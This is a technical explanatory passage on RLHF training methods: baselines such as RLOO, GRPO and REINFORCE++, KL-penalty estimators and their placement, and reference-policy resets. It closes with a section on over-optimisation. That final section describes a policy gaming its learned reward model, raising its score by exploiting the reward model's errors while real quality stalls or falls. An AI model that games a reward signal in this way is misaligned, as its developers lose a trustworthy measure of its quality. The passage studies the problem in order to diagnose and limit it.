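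Many implementations also divide logp[i] by the number of tokens in the response. Lambert notes that this comes from common practice and isn't part of the formal derivation, while Li and colleagues say it helps stabilize training. With this division, training discourages long bad responses less than short ones. If two bad responses both have an advantage of −1, and one has 50 tokens and the other 500, each token of the short response has a weight of −0.02 and each token of the long one only −0.002.

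### Six ways to centre and scale the reward

The ideal baseline is close to the average reward for the current prompt under the current policy. The methods below approximate this average with different amounts of extra sampling. In the formulas, R_i is the reward of response i, and k is the number of responses to the same prompt.

| Method | Advantage | Extra sampling | Effect on the expected gradient |
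|---|---|---|---|
| Moving average | R_i − mean of past rewards | None | None |
| Greedy response (ReMax) | R_i − reward of the greedy response | One response per prompt, scored but not trained on | None |
| Leave-one-out (RLOO) | R_i − mean of the other k − 1 rewards | k responses per prompt, all trained on | None |
| Group mean (Dr. GRPO) | R_i − mean of all k rewards | As for RLOO | Multiplies it by (k − 1)/k |
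| Group mean and standard deviation (GRPO) | (R_i − group mean) / group standard deviation | As for RLOO | Changes the weight of each prompt |
| Whole batch (REINFORCE++) | (R_i − batch mean) / batch standard deviation | None | Rescales all prompts by nearly the same factor |

Ahmadian and colleagues use a moving average as the baseline for plain REINFORCE, taking the mean of all rewards so far in training. This takes almost no computation, and because the baseline depends only on past responses, it doesn't change the average gradient. But every prompt gets the same baseline, and rewards can vary widely. When Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, scores within a single small batch ranged from −14.25 to 7.25, and after a full pass through the data they still ranged from −8.125 to 7.56.

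That range reflects partly the quality of the responses and partly the prompts, since a request for a short story and a question about a capital city produce quite different distributions of scores. Bradley–Terry training leaves offsets between prompts in the scores, and subtracting a single average cannot remove them.

**Greedy response.** Li and colleagues' method, ReMax, generates a second response to each prompt by always choosing the most likely next token, and uses that response's score as the baseline. The prompt and the policy's weights fully determine this greedy response, so it is independent of the sampled one. The baseline adapts to each prompt and rises as the policy improves. However, the policy has to generate twice as much text, and training uses only the scores of the greedy responses.

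A greedy baseline can also make gradient estimates noisier. Li and colleagues analyse a policy with two possible responses and positive rewards. The baseline reduces variance as long as the better response has a probability of at most one half, but it can increase variance once that response dominates. Suppose the responses score 1 and 0, and the policy gives the better one 90% of the time. The true gradient is 0.09. The estimates have a standard deviation of 0.03 without a baseline and 0.27 with the greedy baseline of 1. Even using the exact average reward, 0.9, as the baseline gives a standard deviation of 0.24.

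Li and colleagues see some merit in this, since slower learning at that stage may protect against over-optimisation. For a learned reward model, the problem is also less serious than it looks, because it depends on the scores lying near zero. If both scores were 15 points lower, the standard deviation would be 4.47 without a baseline and still 0.27 with the greedy baseline.

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples k responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the mean reward of the others. Ahmadian and colleagues brought the method to RLHF from *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019), which trained a model to find short routes through 20 points. Taking several samples per problem let the model reach the same performance with less training data, and the model had to encode each problem only once for all its samples. Kool and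 colleagues later credited the underlying idea to Mnih and Rezende (2016).

In RLOO, each response is used for training and also contributes to the baseline for the other responses to the same prompt. To train on 512 responses, ReMax must generate 1,024, whereas RLOO with k = 4 generates only 512, from 128 prompts. But the RLOO batch covers fewer prompts, a trade-off covered in the section on choosing prompts. RLOO also needs a reasonable number of responses per prompt for its baseline to be accurate. With two responses, the baseline is the other response's reward, so it varies as much as any single reward. With eight, the baseline averages seven rewards and has a seventh of the variance.

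Forbidding the policy to give the same response twice would avoid wasting computation on duplicates, but the responses would no longer be independent, and their plain mean would bias the gradient. Kool and colleagues derive the corrections needed in that case. Ordinary sampling from a language model allows duplicates, so it does not need these corrections.

**Group mean.** A program can also subtract the mean of all k rewards, including the response's own. Let S be the sum of the k rewards. Then

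A_i(RLOO) = R_i − (S − R_i)/(k − 1) = (k · R_i − S)/(k − 1) = k/(k − 1) · (R_i − S/k).

The RLOO advantage is therefore k/(k − 1) times the group-mean advantage. Including the response's own reward in the mean breaks the independence condition, but this only shrinks the expected gradient by that same factor for every prompt. With four responses, the expected gradient is three quarters of its proper size, and raising the learning rate by a third corrects for this. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), a variant of GRPO that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses the group-mean advantage, so its advantage differs from RLOO's only by this constant factor.

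### What happens when GRPO divides by the standard deviation

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a policy gives four responses to each of two prompts, A and B. The reward model's scores span seven points for prompt A but are almost identical for prompt B. The table omits the KL penalty, and in its last column, the centred scores are divided by the standard deviation of all eight, which is 1.80.

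| Prompt | Score | RLOO | GRPO | Group mean, then batch standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12 | 4.00 | 1.18 | 1.66 |
| A | −14 | 1.33 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| A | −15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | −19 | −5.33 | −1.57 | −2.22 |
| B | −15.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −15.1 | −0.13 | −1.41 | −0.06 |
| B | −14.9 | 0.13 | 1.41 | 0.06 |
| B | −15.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mean reward is −15 for both prompts. For prompt A, the standard deviation is 2.55, so the best response, which is 3 above the mean, has a GRPO advantage of 3/2.55 = 1.18. For prompt B, the standard deviation is only 0.071, so a response just 0.1 above the mean has an advantage of 1.41. GRPO therefore weights the best response to prompt B more heavily than the best response to prompt A, while RLOO weights the best response to prompt A 30 times as heavily as the best response to prompt B.

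Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best response has a 99.9% chance of beating the worst for prompt A, but only a 55% chance for prompt B. A reward model's errors are easily large enough to reverse a preference that slight, so the score differences for prompt B are probably noise. GRPO still gives both prompts updates of the same overall size, because dividing by the standard deviation makes the squared advantages sum to k unless all the scores are equal.

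Razin and colleagues found that a policy learns slowly from prompts whose responses all have similar scores. Dividing by the standard deviation of those scores fixes this, but it amplifies small errors as well as small real differences. The division therefore helps if the reward model reliably ranks responses with similar scores, and does harm if it doesn't.

The case for dividing by the standard deviation is stronger when the reward is verifiable. Suppose one of eight attempts at a mathematics problem is correct. Subtracting the mean gives the correct attempt an advantage of 0.875, and dividing by the standard deviation raises this to 2.65. The small spread of rewards here comes from a rare success on a hard problem, and the checker's result is reliable. Dr. GRPO drops the division, and Lambert identifies the drawback that problems the policy can only just solve then get less weight. However,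 the division also gives more weight to very easy problems. If seven of the eight attempts are correct, the one failure has an advantage of −2.65.

### REINFORCE++ and whole-batch normalisation

*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the division but uses a single standard deviation for the whole batch. The basic version samples one response per prompt, subtracts the batch mean, and divides by the batch standard deviation. The batch typically contains 1,024 responses or more, so a single response hardly affects either number and the bias is negligible. The same standard deviation also scales every prompt.

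The batch mean is still the same for every prompt, so the basic version shares the moving average's weakness. If the reward model scored all the responses to prompt B ten points higher, around −5, for reasons unrelated to their quality, the batch mean would be −10 and the standard deviation 5.3. All four responses to prompt A would have advantages between −0.38 and −1.69, and all four to prompt B would have advantages of about 0.94. The update would discourage even the best response to A and encourage even the worst response to B. These errors cancel over many batches, but they add noise to individual updates.

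A second version, REINFORCE++ with baseline, deals with this by sampling several responses per prompt and subtracting the group mean before dividing by the batch's standard deviation. This method, shown in the last column of the table above, removes the offset between prompts and leaves the small differences within prompt B small.

REINFORCE++ keeps much of PPO, despite its name. It reuses each batch for several updates and applies PPO's clipping, which limits how far those updates can change a token's probability. Hu and colleagues describe the version with a baseline as PPO without the value network.

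They also give a theoretical argument against GRPO. Assuming normally distributed rewards, they prove that the expected GRPO advantage of a response differs from its true advantage, because the response's own reward affects the standard deviation. The proof is correct, but its conclusion holds for any rescaling, including division by the standard deviation of a very large batch, unless that standard deviation happens to equal 1. In their model, GRPO's expected advantage always has the right sign, and the only distortion is that extreme rewards shrink more than moderate ones. The different scales for prompts A and B are a bigger problem, which the proof does not address because it covers a single prompt.

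Two of their other objections are weaker. They warn that GRPO's advantages explode when the scores in a group are nearly equal, but the scores' differences from the mean shrink along with the standard deviation, so no advantage can exceed √(k − 1), which is 1.73 for four responses. They also object that comparing responses within a group teaches a policy to beat its own other responses to the same prompt rather than to be good in general. Subtracting a leave-one-out mean cannot have that effect, because it leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so the objection applies at most to dividing by the standard deviation.

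### The chat experiment

Hu and colleagues compared four methods by using each to train an instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B on 20,000 varied prompts. All four used a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on about 700,000 human preference pairs. The team then tested the policies on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

| Method | Responses per prompt | Score | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
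| GRPO | 4 | 46.8 | 860 |
| REINFORCE++ | 1 | 46.7 | 832 |
| ReMax | 1, plus 1 greedy | 45.1 | 805 |
| RLOO | 4 | 44.6 | 866 |

REINFORCE++ matched GRPO with a quarter as many responses to each prompt. Hu and colleagues conclude that several responses per prompt are unnecessary for general chat, and possibly worse than one. But they were testing their own method, and they report no error bars. On 500 prompts, the size of the original Arena-Hard, a score near 46% would have a standard error of about two points if each prompt were an independent win or loss, and all the scores in the table fall within 2.2 points of each other. They also emphasise that REINFORCE++ had the highest score per token, but its 0.0561 is effectively tied with ReMax's 0.0560.

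The results do not support the worry about prompt B. GRPO scored higher than RLOO, even though only GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation. The methods also differ in other ways, including where they apply the KL penalty, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the division.

The training curves support the concern more. GRPO's reward rose quickly, but so did its KL divergence from the reference policy, while REINFORCE++ reached a good reward with much less drift. Hu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that GRPO was exploiting the reward model. Updates driven by scoring noise would also move the policy without improving it, but a KL penalty that was weaker in practice would have the same effect, and the two methods' benchmark scores were the same.

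### Tests with verifiable rewards

The remaining experiments by Hu and colleagues use verifiable rewards, and most of them favour whole-batch normalisation by small margins. On logic puzzles, REINFORCE++ averaged 62.1 and GRPO 55.7, and the advantage came from the harder puzzles. After training on a standard set of mathematics problems, GRPO scored 73.0 on similar problems and REINFORCE++ 72.0, but REINFORCE++ was one to two points ahead on two harder competitions. When the policy had to write and run Python code to solve problems, REINFORCE++ with baseline averaged 24.1 over five competitions and GRPO 22.6. That version also uses a different form of KL penalty, so normalisation may not explain the whole difference.

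Hu and colleagues' most dramatic claim is about overfitting. They trained policies on only 30 questions from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and tested them on the 2025 questions. GRPO solved 95.0% of the training questions and none of the new ones, while REINFORCE++ solved 71.0% and 2.5%. But 2.5% of a 30-question test is less than one question. The gap looks much larger when success within 16 attempts is counted, with scores of 0.4 for GRPO and 40.0 for REINFORCE++. However, 40% of 30 questions is 12, while 0.4% is about an eighth of a question, so the 0.4 may be a fraction and the 40.0 a percentage. In that case, the two methods did equally well on this measure.

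Hu and colleagues cite other groups' comparisons of the two kinds of normalisation. The largest is ScaleRL, by Khatri and colleagues (2025), which ran comparisons of 16,000 GPU-hours and, they report, found whole-batch normalisation slightly better than GRPO's in both computing efficiency and final performance. They also cite LitePPO (2025), which found training more stable with the batch's standard deviation than with the group's, and DLER (2025), which found that when long responses were cut off, accuracy declined under group normalisation but held steady under batch normalisation. LitePPO may not be fully independent, because one of its authors has the same name as REINFORCE++'s first author, Jian Hu.

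All three projects trained models for reasoning, where verifiable rewards are the norm, so they are weak evidence about learned reward models. With pass-or-fail rewards, a group's standard deviation is small when the problem is very hard or very easy for the policy. With learned scores, it can also be small because the responses are equally good, and GRPO then magnifies differences that are mostly errors in the scores. This is a stronger reason to avoid dividing by each group's standard deviation when training against a reward model than the reasoning experiments provide, but it rests on arithmetic rather than experimental results. In the one chat experiment above that used a learned reward model, GRPO did no worse than the alternatives.

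## The KL penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point

The KL penalty changes the policy that training leads toward, whereas a baseline only reduces the noise in an update. For every positive value of the KL coefficient β, there is exactly one best policy, given by a short formula. The formula also shows how strongly a given β constrains the policy, which depends heavily on the scale of the reward model's scores.

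### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt x, define a new distribution over responses:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

r(x, y) = β · [log π*(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) + log Z(x)].

When we put this into the objective J, the reference policy cancels:

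J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)] = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole sequence of states.

The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Dividing by Z(x) cancels the offset c(x) that Bradley–Terry training leaves in the scores.

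In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula as Bayes' rule, which updates the prior belief in each possibility by multiplying it by the strength of the evidence. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. On this reading, training fits the policy to a posterior that nobody can compute directly.

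With a Bradley–Terry reward model, the exponential of the score gap between two responses is the predicted odds that a person prefers the first to the second. When β = 1, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds between the two responses by these preference odds. When β = 0.01, it multiplies them by the preference odds raised to the 100th power. An update that large would be justified by 100 independent pieces of evidence, each as strong as the reward model's one prediction.

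Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or splits it among several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and stress that it would happen even with a perfect reward model, because maximising the average score does not reward variety. For example, a policy that always suggested the same highest-scoring name for a cat would be optimal. They cite earlier work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code that showed signs of such degeneration, including less fluent and less varied text.

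In the Bayesian reading, training can fail in two ways. The target posterior can be wrong because the reward model or β is bad, or the policy can approximate the right posterior poorly. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that this reading gives limited guidance on choosing settings such as β.

### How strong a given β is

In the formula, β sets how strongly a difference in score changes the policy's probabilities. If one response scores Δ more than another, the best policy multiplies the starting policy's odds between them by e^(Δ/β), so each point of score difference adds 1/β nats to the log-odds.

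Suppose the reference policy gives a certain response once in a million samples, and the reward model scores it 1 point above every other response.

| β | Factor on the odds for a score gap of 1 | Best policy's probability of the rare response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.0003% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 490 million | 99.8% |
| 0.01 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | Practically 100% |

A policy that always gives the rare response has a KL divergence of log(1,000,000) = 13.8 nats from the starting policy. With β = 0.01, the penalty is 0.14 points, against a gain of 1 point. With β = 0.1, the penalty would be 1.38 points, so the best policy gives the response only occasionally.

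A gap of 1 point is modest for a learned reward. The scores for prompt A in the previous section's example spanned seven points. With β = 0.05, a seven-point gap can offset a 140-nat difference in log-probability under the reference policy. If the reference policy's text averages 1 nat per token, 140 nats is the entire negative log-probability of a 140-token response. The best policy may then favour a text that the reference policy would essentially never write.

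A value of β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the spread of the scores. Shah and colleagues, whose experiments are described below, cite GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), who make a similar point. They argue that how much variety remains after training depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and on the scale of the rewards relative to the reference probabilities.

If β is small and nobody has rescaled the scores, the best policy is so far from the reference policy that the penalty barely constrains it. A real run stops long before reaching that policy, and how far it gets depends largely on the learning rate and on when the developer stops it. The claim about the learning rate is inferred from the formula, not from experiments. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping a run once its KL divergence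 reaches a chosen threshold.

Even a small penalty can matter when the reward model gives several phrasings of an answer the same score. Noise in the updates will still shift the policy between those phrasings, and only the penalty pulls it back toward its starting point. PPO adds a second restraint by clipping updates relative to a recent version of the policy. He, Qu and colleagues point out in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* that researchers have paid little attention to the trade-off between the two restraints.

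### Where the penalty enters the update

Let δ_t be the log-probability ratio log π − log π_ref at token t, and let δ be the sum of these ratios over the response. Implementations apply the penalty in one of three places.

1. The whole response's reward. The program subtracts βδ from the score, as in the pseudocode in the previous section, and every token has the same weight.
2. Each token's remaining reward. Token t is charged only for β(δ_t + … + δ_T), the part of the penalty that comes from itself and later tokens. A token cannot affect the tokens before it, so the omitted terms average to zero. The expected gradient stays the same and its noise falls. PPO commonly uses this form.
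3. The loss. The program leaves the score alone, adds β times an estimate of the KL divergence to the loss, and lets automatic differentiation find the gradient. GRPO made this form popular.

With GRPO, the third option makes the penalty's strength depend on the spread of scores in each group. GRPO divides the centred scores by the group's standard deviation but does not divide the penalty, so the penalty's effective coefficient, measured against the raw scores, is β times that standard deviation. In the previous section's example, the standard deviation was 2.55 for prompt A and 0.071 for prompt B. The same β is therefore 36 times weaker for prompt B, whose score differences were probably noise. This could be one reason GRPO drifted further from the reference policy than REINFORCE++ did in the chat experiment.

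### Three estimators and their gradients

The KL divergence is an average over all possible responses, so a program has to estimate it from samples. The researcher John Schulman described three estimators in a widely used blog post:

k1 = δ,  k2 = δ²/2,  k3 = e^(−δ) − 1 + δ.

The average of k1 is the KL divergence by definition, though single values are often negative. k2 is never negative, but its average differs from the KL divergence. k3 is also never negative, and its average is the KL divergence because the policy's average of e^(−δ) = π_ref/π is 1. It also usually varies less than k1, so it looked like the best choice, and GRPO adopted it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, warn that when the two distributions differ greatly, this advantage can disappear and k3's variance can even be infinite.

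Their main objection is that training needs the gradient of the KL divergence, and a good estimate of the value may have a bad gradient. Changing the weights changes the average of δ in two ways, by changing δ for each response and by changing how often the policy gives that response:

∇KL = E[∇δ] + E[δ · ∇log π] = 0 + E[δ · ∇log π].

The first term is zero by the identity that justifies baselines. Differentiating an estimate in the loss computes only the first kind of change, while REINFORCE computes only the second when the estimate is in the reward. The results below are for samples from the current policy and treat the response as a single action.

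- k1 in the reward multiplies ∇log π by δ, which is exactly right.
- k1 in the loss gives ∇log π, which averages to zero. It adds noise and no restraint.
- k2 in the loss gives δ · ∇log π. This is also exactly right, even though k2's value is biased.
- k3 in the loss gives (1 − e^(−δ)) · ∇log π, whose average is the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence with the two policies swapped.
- k3 in the reward gives the correct gradient minus the gradient of that swapped divergence.

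Liu and colleagues present the match between k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss as their discovery. Tang and Munos (2025) had derived the same gradient for k2 four months earlier in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*.

The differences are easier to see for a policy with only two possible answers. As in the previous section, p = σ(θ) is the probability of the first answer. The table gives the average slope of each penalty with respect to θ. A positive slope means that the penalty lowers p.

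| Penalty | p = 0.5, reference 0.2 | p = 0.1, reference 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True KL divergence | 0.347 | −0.198 |
| k1 in the reward, or k2 in the loss | 0.347 | −0.198 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.300 | −0.400 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.047 | 0.202 |

In the last column, the policy gives the first answer too rarely, so the penalty should raise p. With k3 in the reward, the penalty lowers p further, because k3 is never negative and so penalises an answer for becoming less likely than it was under the reference policy.

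k3 in the loss has the right sign but the wrong strength. For a response that has become 6 nats more likely, like the one in the first section's example, the correct gradient has a weight of 6, while k3 gives 0.998, and its weight can never exceed 1. For a response that has become 6 nats less likely, the weights are −6 and −402.

The swapped divergence also has a different best policy, which Tang and Munos give as β · π_ref(y|x)/(λ − r(x, y)), where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the one-in-a-million response above and β = 0.1, this policy gives the rare response about 90% of the time, compared with 2.2% under the usual penalty. The swapped divergence heavily penalizes dropping responses the reference policy often gives, but only lightly penalizes adding ones it almost never gives. This works poorly with a learned reward, since many of the texts that a reward model scores too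 highly are ones the reference policy rarely writes.

Tang and Munos argue that k3 in the loss restrains the policy only by accident. The term e^(−δ) − 1 averages to zero, so multiplying it by any constant leaves the estimate of the divergence unbiased. But the gradient of the loss is proportional to that constant, so setting it to zero removes the restraint.

AlpacaFarm, a software package for RLHF, replaces negative values of k1 with zero, which reduces variance but biases the estimate (*Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, 2023). In the table's first case, this would raise the estimate from 0.22 to 0.46.

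### Whole responses and single tokens

GRPO applies its estimator to each token and adds up the results. This gives a different gradient from a penalty on the whole response, even if the estimator is correct for each token. With k2 in the loss for every token, the weight on ∇log π for token t is δ_t, whereas with a penalty on the whole response, that weight is δ_t + … + δ_T.

Suppose a policy opens with "Certainly!", which the reference policy does almost as often, and always continues with a sales pitch that the reference policy would almost never write. The log-ratio is 0.1 for the opening and totals 6 for the rest of the response. The token-level penalty on the opening has a weight of 0.1, while the whole-response penalty has a weight of 6.1 and so also discourages the opening for leading to the pitch.

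The objective J contains the divergence of the whole response, but the token-level loss follows only part of that divergence's gradient. Squaring the response's total δ, rather than each token's, would restore the missing part. Tang and Munos point out that with k3, the token-level loss does not follow even part of the gradient of a whole-response divergence. This is because k3 swaps the two policies at each token, while the preceding text is still sampled from the trained policy.

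Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, nevertheless recommend the token-level version for reasoning models. When a response contains thousands of tokens of reasoning, the whole-response penalty penalizes an early token for divergence at every later token, and they see little benefit in this when the reward is reliable. They also construct token-level estimators with both the right value and the right gradient. The simplest multiplies constant(δ_t) by π/constant(π), which always equals 1 but has the gradient ∇log π.

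### Stale samples

All these gradients assume that the responses were sampled from the current policy π. But developers often reuse a batch for several updates, or generate text in parallel with training, so the responses come from an older policy μ. The standard correction weights each sample by π/μ, so that the average over μ's responses estimates the average over π's.

If the penalty is in the reward, PPO applies this ratio to it along with the rest of the advantage. If it is in the loss, the program has to apply the ratio separately, and Liu and colleagues report that implementations usually omit this step. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines which weights each form of the penalty needs. Zhang and Ba multiply each token's estimate by that token's ratio.

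An exact correction for whole responses is impractical. If the current policy makes each token 1% more likely than the old one did, the ratio of their probabilities for a 1,000-token response is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, and a few such responses would dominate the batch. Developers therefore use per-token ratios and accept some bias.

### Experiments on placement

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared k1 and k3 in the reward and in the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics questions, with a checker providing the reward. They used RLOO with five responses per prompt, up to 1,024 tokens per response, a batch size of 256 and samples from the current policy. They tried β from 0.05 to 1.

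| Penalty | Training |
|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Stable, with the best results |
| k3 in the loss | Stable, with lower results |
| k1 in the loss | Unstable at several values of β |
| k3 in the reward | Partial or complete collapse at every β |

k1 in the loss should behave like training with no penalty, since its gradient averages to zero. Some of the Qwen runs did, but Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Shah and colleagues suggest that the term's noise is to blame. The collapse with k3 in the reward is what the two-answer example would lead us to expect.

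The comparison between the two stable versions, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, matters most because both are in common use. With β = 0.05, Qwen scored an average of 6% higher with k1 in the reward on two mathematics tests and 19% higher on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions. Llama scored 16% higher in mathematics and 4% higher in science. These are relative improvements, not percentage points, and each result is an average over three runs.

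In another test with Qwen, the researchers used the same estimator in both the reward and the loss, which gives a correct gradient with either k1 or k3. At β = 0.1, both versions beat using k3 in the loss alone. This supports the view that a correct gradient matters more than the choice of estimator.

However, all these comparisons use the same β for different penalties, which doesn't make the penalties equally strong. Lower values of β gave better results for both stable versions, and the lowest value in the main experiment was 0.05. k3 may have done worse partly because its penalty was too strong, so a smaller β might have narrowed the gap.

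Tang and Munos avoided this problem by plotting training reward against KL divergence. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same mathematics questions. With β = 0.001, the correct gradient and k3 in the loss reached about the same reward at any given divergence. They suggest this is because the policy stayed so close to the reference that the two directions of KL divergence were nearly equal. With k1 in the loss, the policy drifted furthest for the same reward.

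The correct gradient had a clear advantage in the second experiment, where the policy started far from its reference. An 8B model was trained to imitate a 70B model by minimising the KL divergence between them, with no reward. Token-level k3 in the loss made little progress. The correct token-level gradient reduced the divergence, and the whole-response gradient reduced it faster, especially with a leave-one-out baseline. These results don't show which method produces the best assistant.

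Zhang and Ba's results suggest the opposite about whole-response penalties and the penalty's direction. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine. GRPO averaged 31.2% over seven sets of questions, and 34.8% with a moving reference policy and its usual token-level k3 penalty. WARP, an earlier method with a whole-response penalty and a moving reference policy, averaged 10.6%. Since WARP is a complete method of its own, its low score may have causes other than the whole-response penalty.

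They then replaced k3 with a nearly exact calculation over the 32 most likely tokens at each position, plus a sample from the rest. Performance rose to 42.3% with the swapped divergence but only to 36.4% with the usual one. Adding a term that spreads probability over more tokens raised performance with the usual divergence to 42.5%, which suggests that the swapped version helped mainly by preserving variety.

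The evidence against k1 in the loss and k3 in the reward is strong, because theory and experiments agree. The choice between k1 in the reward and token-level penalties in the loss is less settled. These experiments used verifiable rewards or no reward. With a learned reward, k3 in the loss may penalize rare, high-scoring texts too little, which is a further reason to put k1 in the reward.

### Resetting or averaging the reference policy

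A KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy limits useful changes as well as harmful ones. Developers can instead update the reference during training. ProRL, a method for long training runs on reasoning tasks, periodically replaces the reference with a copy of the current policy. According to Liu and colleagues, these resets preserve the penalty's stabilising effect without reducing performance.

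Resetting the reference to the current policy changes the objective. With an initial reference π_ref, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). If training reaches this policy and it becomes the new reference, the next round's optimum is proportional to π_ref · exp(2r/β), and after n such rounds the policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(nr/β). Ten complete rounds with β = 1 therefore have the same optimum as one run with β = 0.1. Real runs reset before they reach the optimum, but each reset still removes the penalty for all earlier drift.

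A moving average makes the same change gradually. Zhang and Ba update the reference policy's weights by

θ_ref ← η · θ_ref + (1 − η) · θ,

with η = 0.99 and one update every ten training steps. The reference then lags behind the policy by roughly a thousand steps. It takes no extra memory compared with a fixed reference, since both need a second set of weights. On six mathematics benchmarks, GRPO with a moving reference raised the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 50.3% to 52.8%.

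Zhang and Ba also derive a condition for stable training, α · β · λ_max < 1 + η. Here α is the learning rate, β is the strength of the penalty, and λ_max measures how much the policy's probabilities change when its weights move in the most sensitive direction. If the product exceeds the limit, each correction overshoots by more than the drift it was meant to correct. A strong penalty can therefore destabilise training unless the learning rate is low enough. The derivation assumes that the reward gradient and the policy's sensitivity barely change over many steps.

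In the same analysis, if the reward gradient is constant, the policy settles at a fixed distance from the reference while both keep moving. The penalty then limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it drifts in total. This suits a reliable reward that keeps leading to better solutions. With a learned reward, the penalty no longer keeps the policy near the text on which the scores were trustworthy, so a developer would still need to measure the policy's distance from the original model.

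### Dropping the penalty

Some recent recipes for reasoning models, such as DAPO (2025), use no KL penalty. According to Shah and colleagues, the aim is to save memory and let the policy explore more freely. Prime-RL, a training library, seems to have removed its KL loss. In Shah and colleagues' own test on predicting the inputs and outputs of short programs, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model did best with no penalty.

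The formula for the best policy gives another reason why a pass-or-fail reward needs a weaker KL penalty. If the reference policy solves a problem with probability q and β is close to zero, the best policy is the reference policy restricted to correct responses. It keeps their relative probabilities because they all have the same score. Its KL divergence from the reference is log(1/q), which is only 2.1 nats if one attempt in eight succeeds. Korbak and colleagues describe the same construction for a model that must never curse but should otherwise write as before.

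A learned reward model gives different responses different scores, so no group of responses ties for best. As the KL coefficient β approaches zero, the optimal policy moves from good responses to slightly higher-scoring ones and finally to the single highest-scoring text, however unlikely that text was under the reference policy. The KL divergence from the reference policy can be hundreds of nats, and the highest score may well be a reward model error.

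Even with a checker, dropping the penalty is different from making β very small. Without the penalty, every policy that always passes the checker is equally good, including one that repeats a single solution. Some runs also need the penalty for stability. Shah and colleagues trained the 4B model on number puzzles with samples that lagged well behind the current policy. Training was unstable without a penalty, but stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss at β = 0.005. Zhang and Ba found that they needed a small β to prevent collapse when they trained all of a model's weights.

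Dropping the KL penalty still saves memory when the reward is learned, since a reference policy with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB at two bytes per parameter. The argument that dropping it helps exploration is weaker, because RLHF usually starts from a model whose answers are already decent and aims to choose better among them rather than to discover long new chains of reasoning. Large drift is acceptable when the reward is reliable, but a learned reward lacks that reliability.

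Developers who still want to save the memory could stop training early instead of using a penalty. They would need the reference policy to measure the drift, but could load it every few hundred steps and run it on a small sample of responses. If *Conditioning Predictive Models* is right that early stopping does about as well as an explicit penalty, quality would suffer little, but only if they stop before the policy starts exploiting the reward model's errors.

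## Over-optimisation: when the score rises and quality does not

A policy's score can keep rising after its answers have stopped improving, or while they get worse. This is over-optimisation, a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Lambert points out that the score also rises on validation prompts, so the usual check for overfitting does not reveal the problem. The *R-Align* policy that collapsed while its reward kept rising is an example.

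### Why training finds the reward model's errors

Write the score as r = q + e, where q is the quality people would see in a response and e is the reward model's error. The REINFORCE gradient then splits in two:

E[r · ∇log π] = E[q · ∇log π] + E[e · ∇log π].

The REINFORCE update does not separate a response's quality from the reward model's error. It reinforces a response that the reward model overrates by 2 points as strongly as one that is 2 points better.

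If the errors were random noise of constant size, training would waste some effort but still raise quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that when quality q and error e are independent and normally distributed, each extra point of score adds Var(q)/(Var(q) + Var(e)) points of quality on average. With variances of 1 and 0.5, each point of score adds two thirds of a point of quality, however far training goes. Quality falls only if the errors get worse as the policy changes.

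During over-optimisation, responses get worse while their scores rise because the reward model learned from the responses of earlier models and training moves the policy away from those. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the resulting gap between average score and average quality by C · √L. L is the reward model's mean squared error on the kind of data it was trained on. C is the root mean square, over that same data, of the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one.

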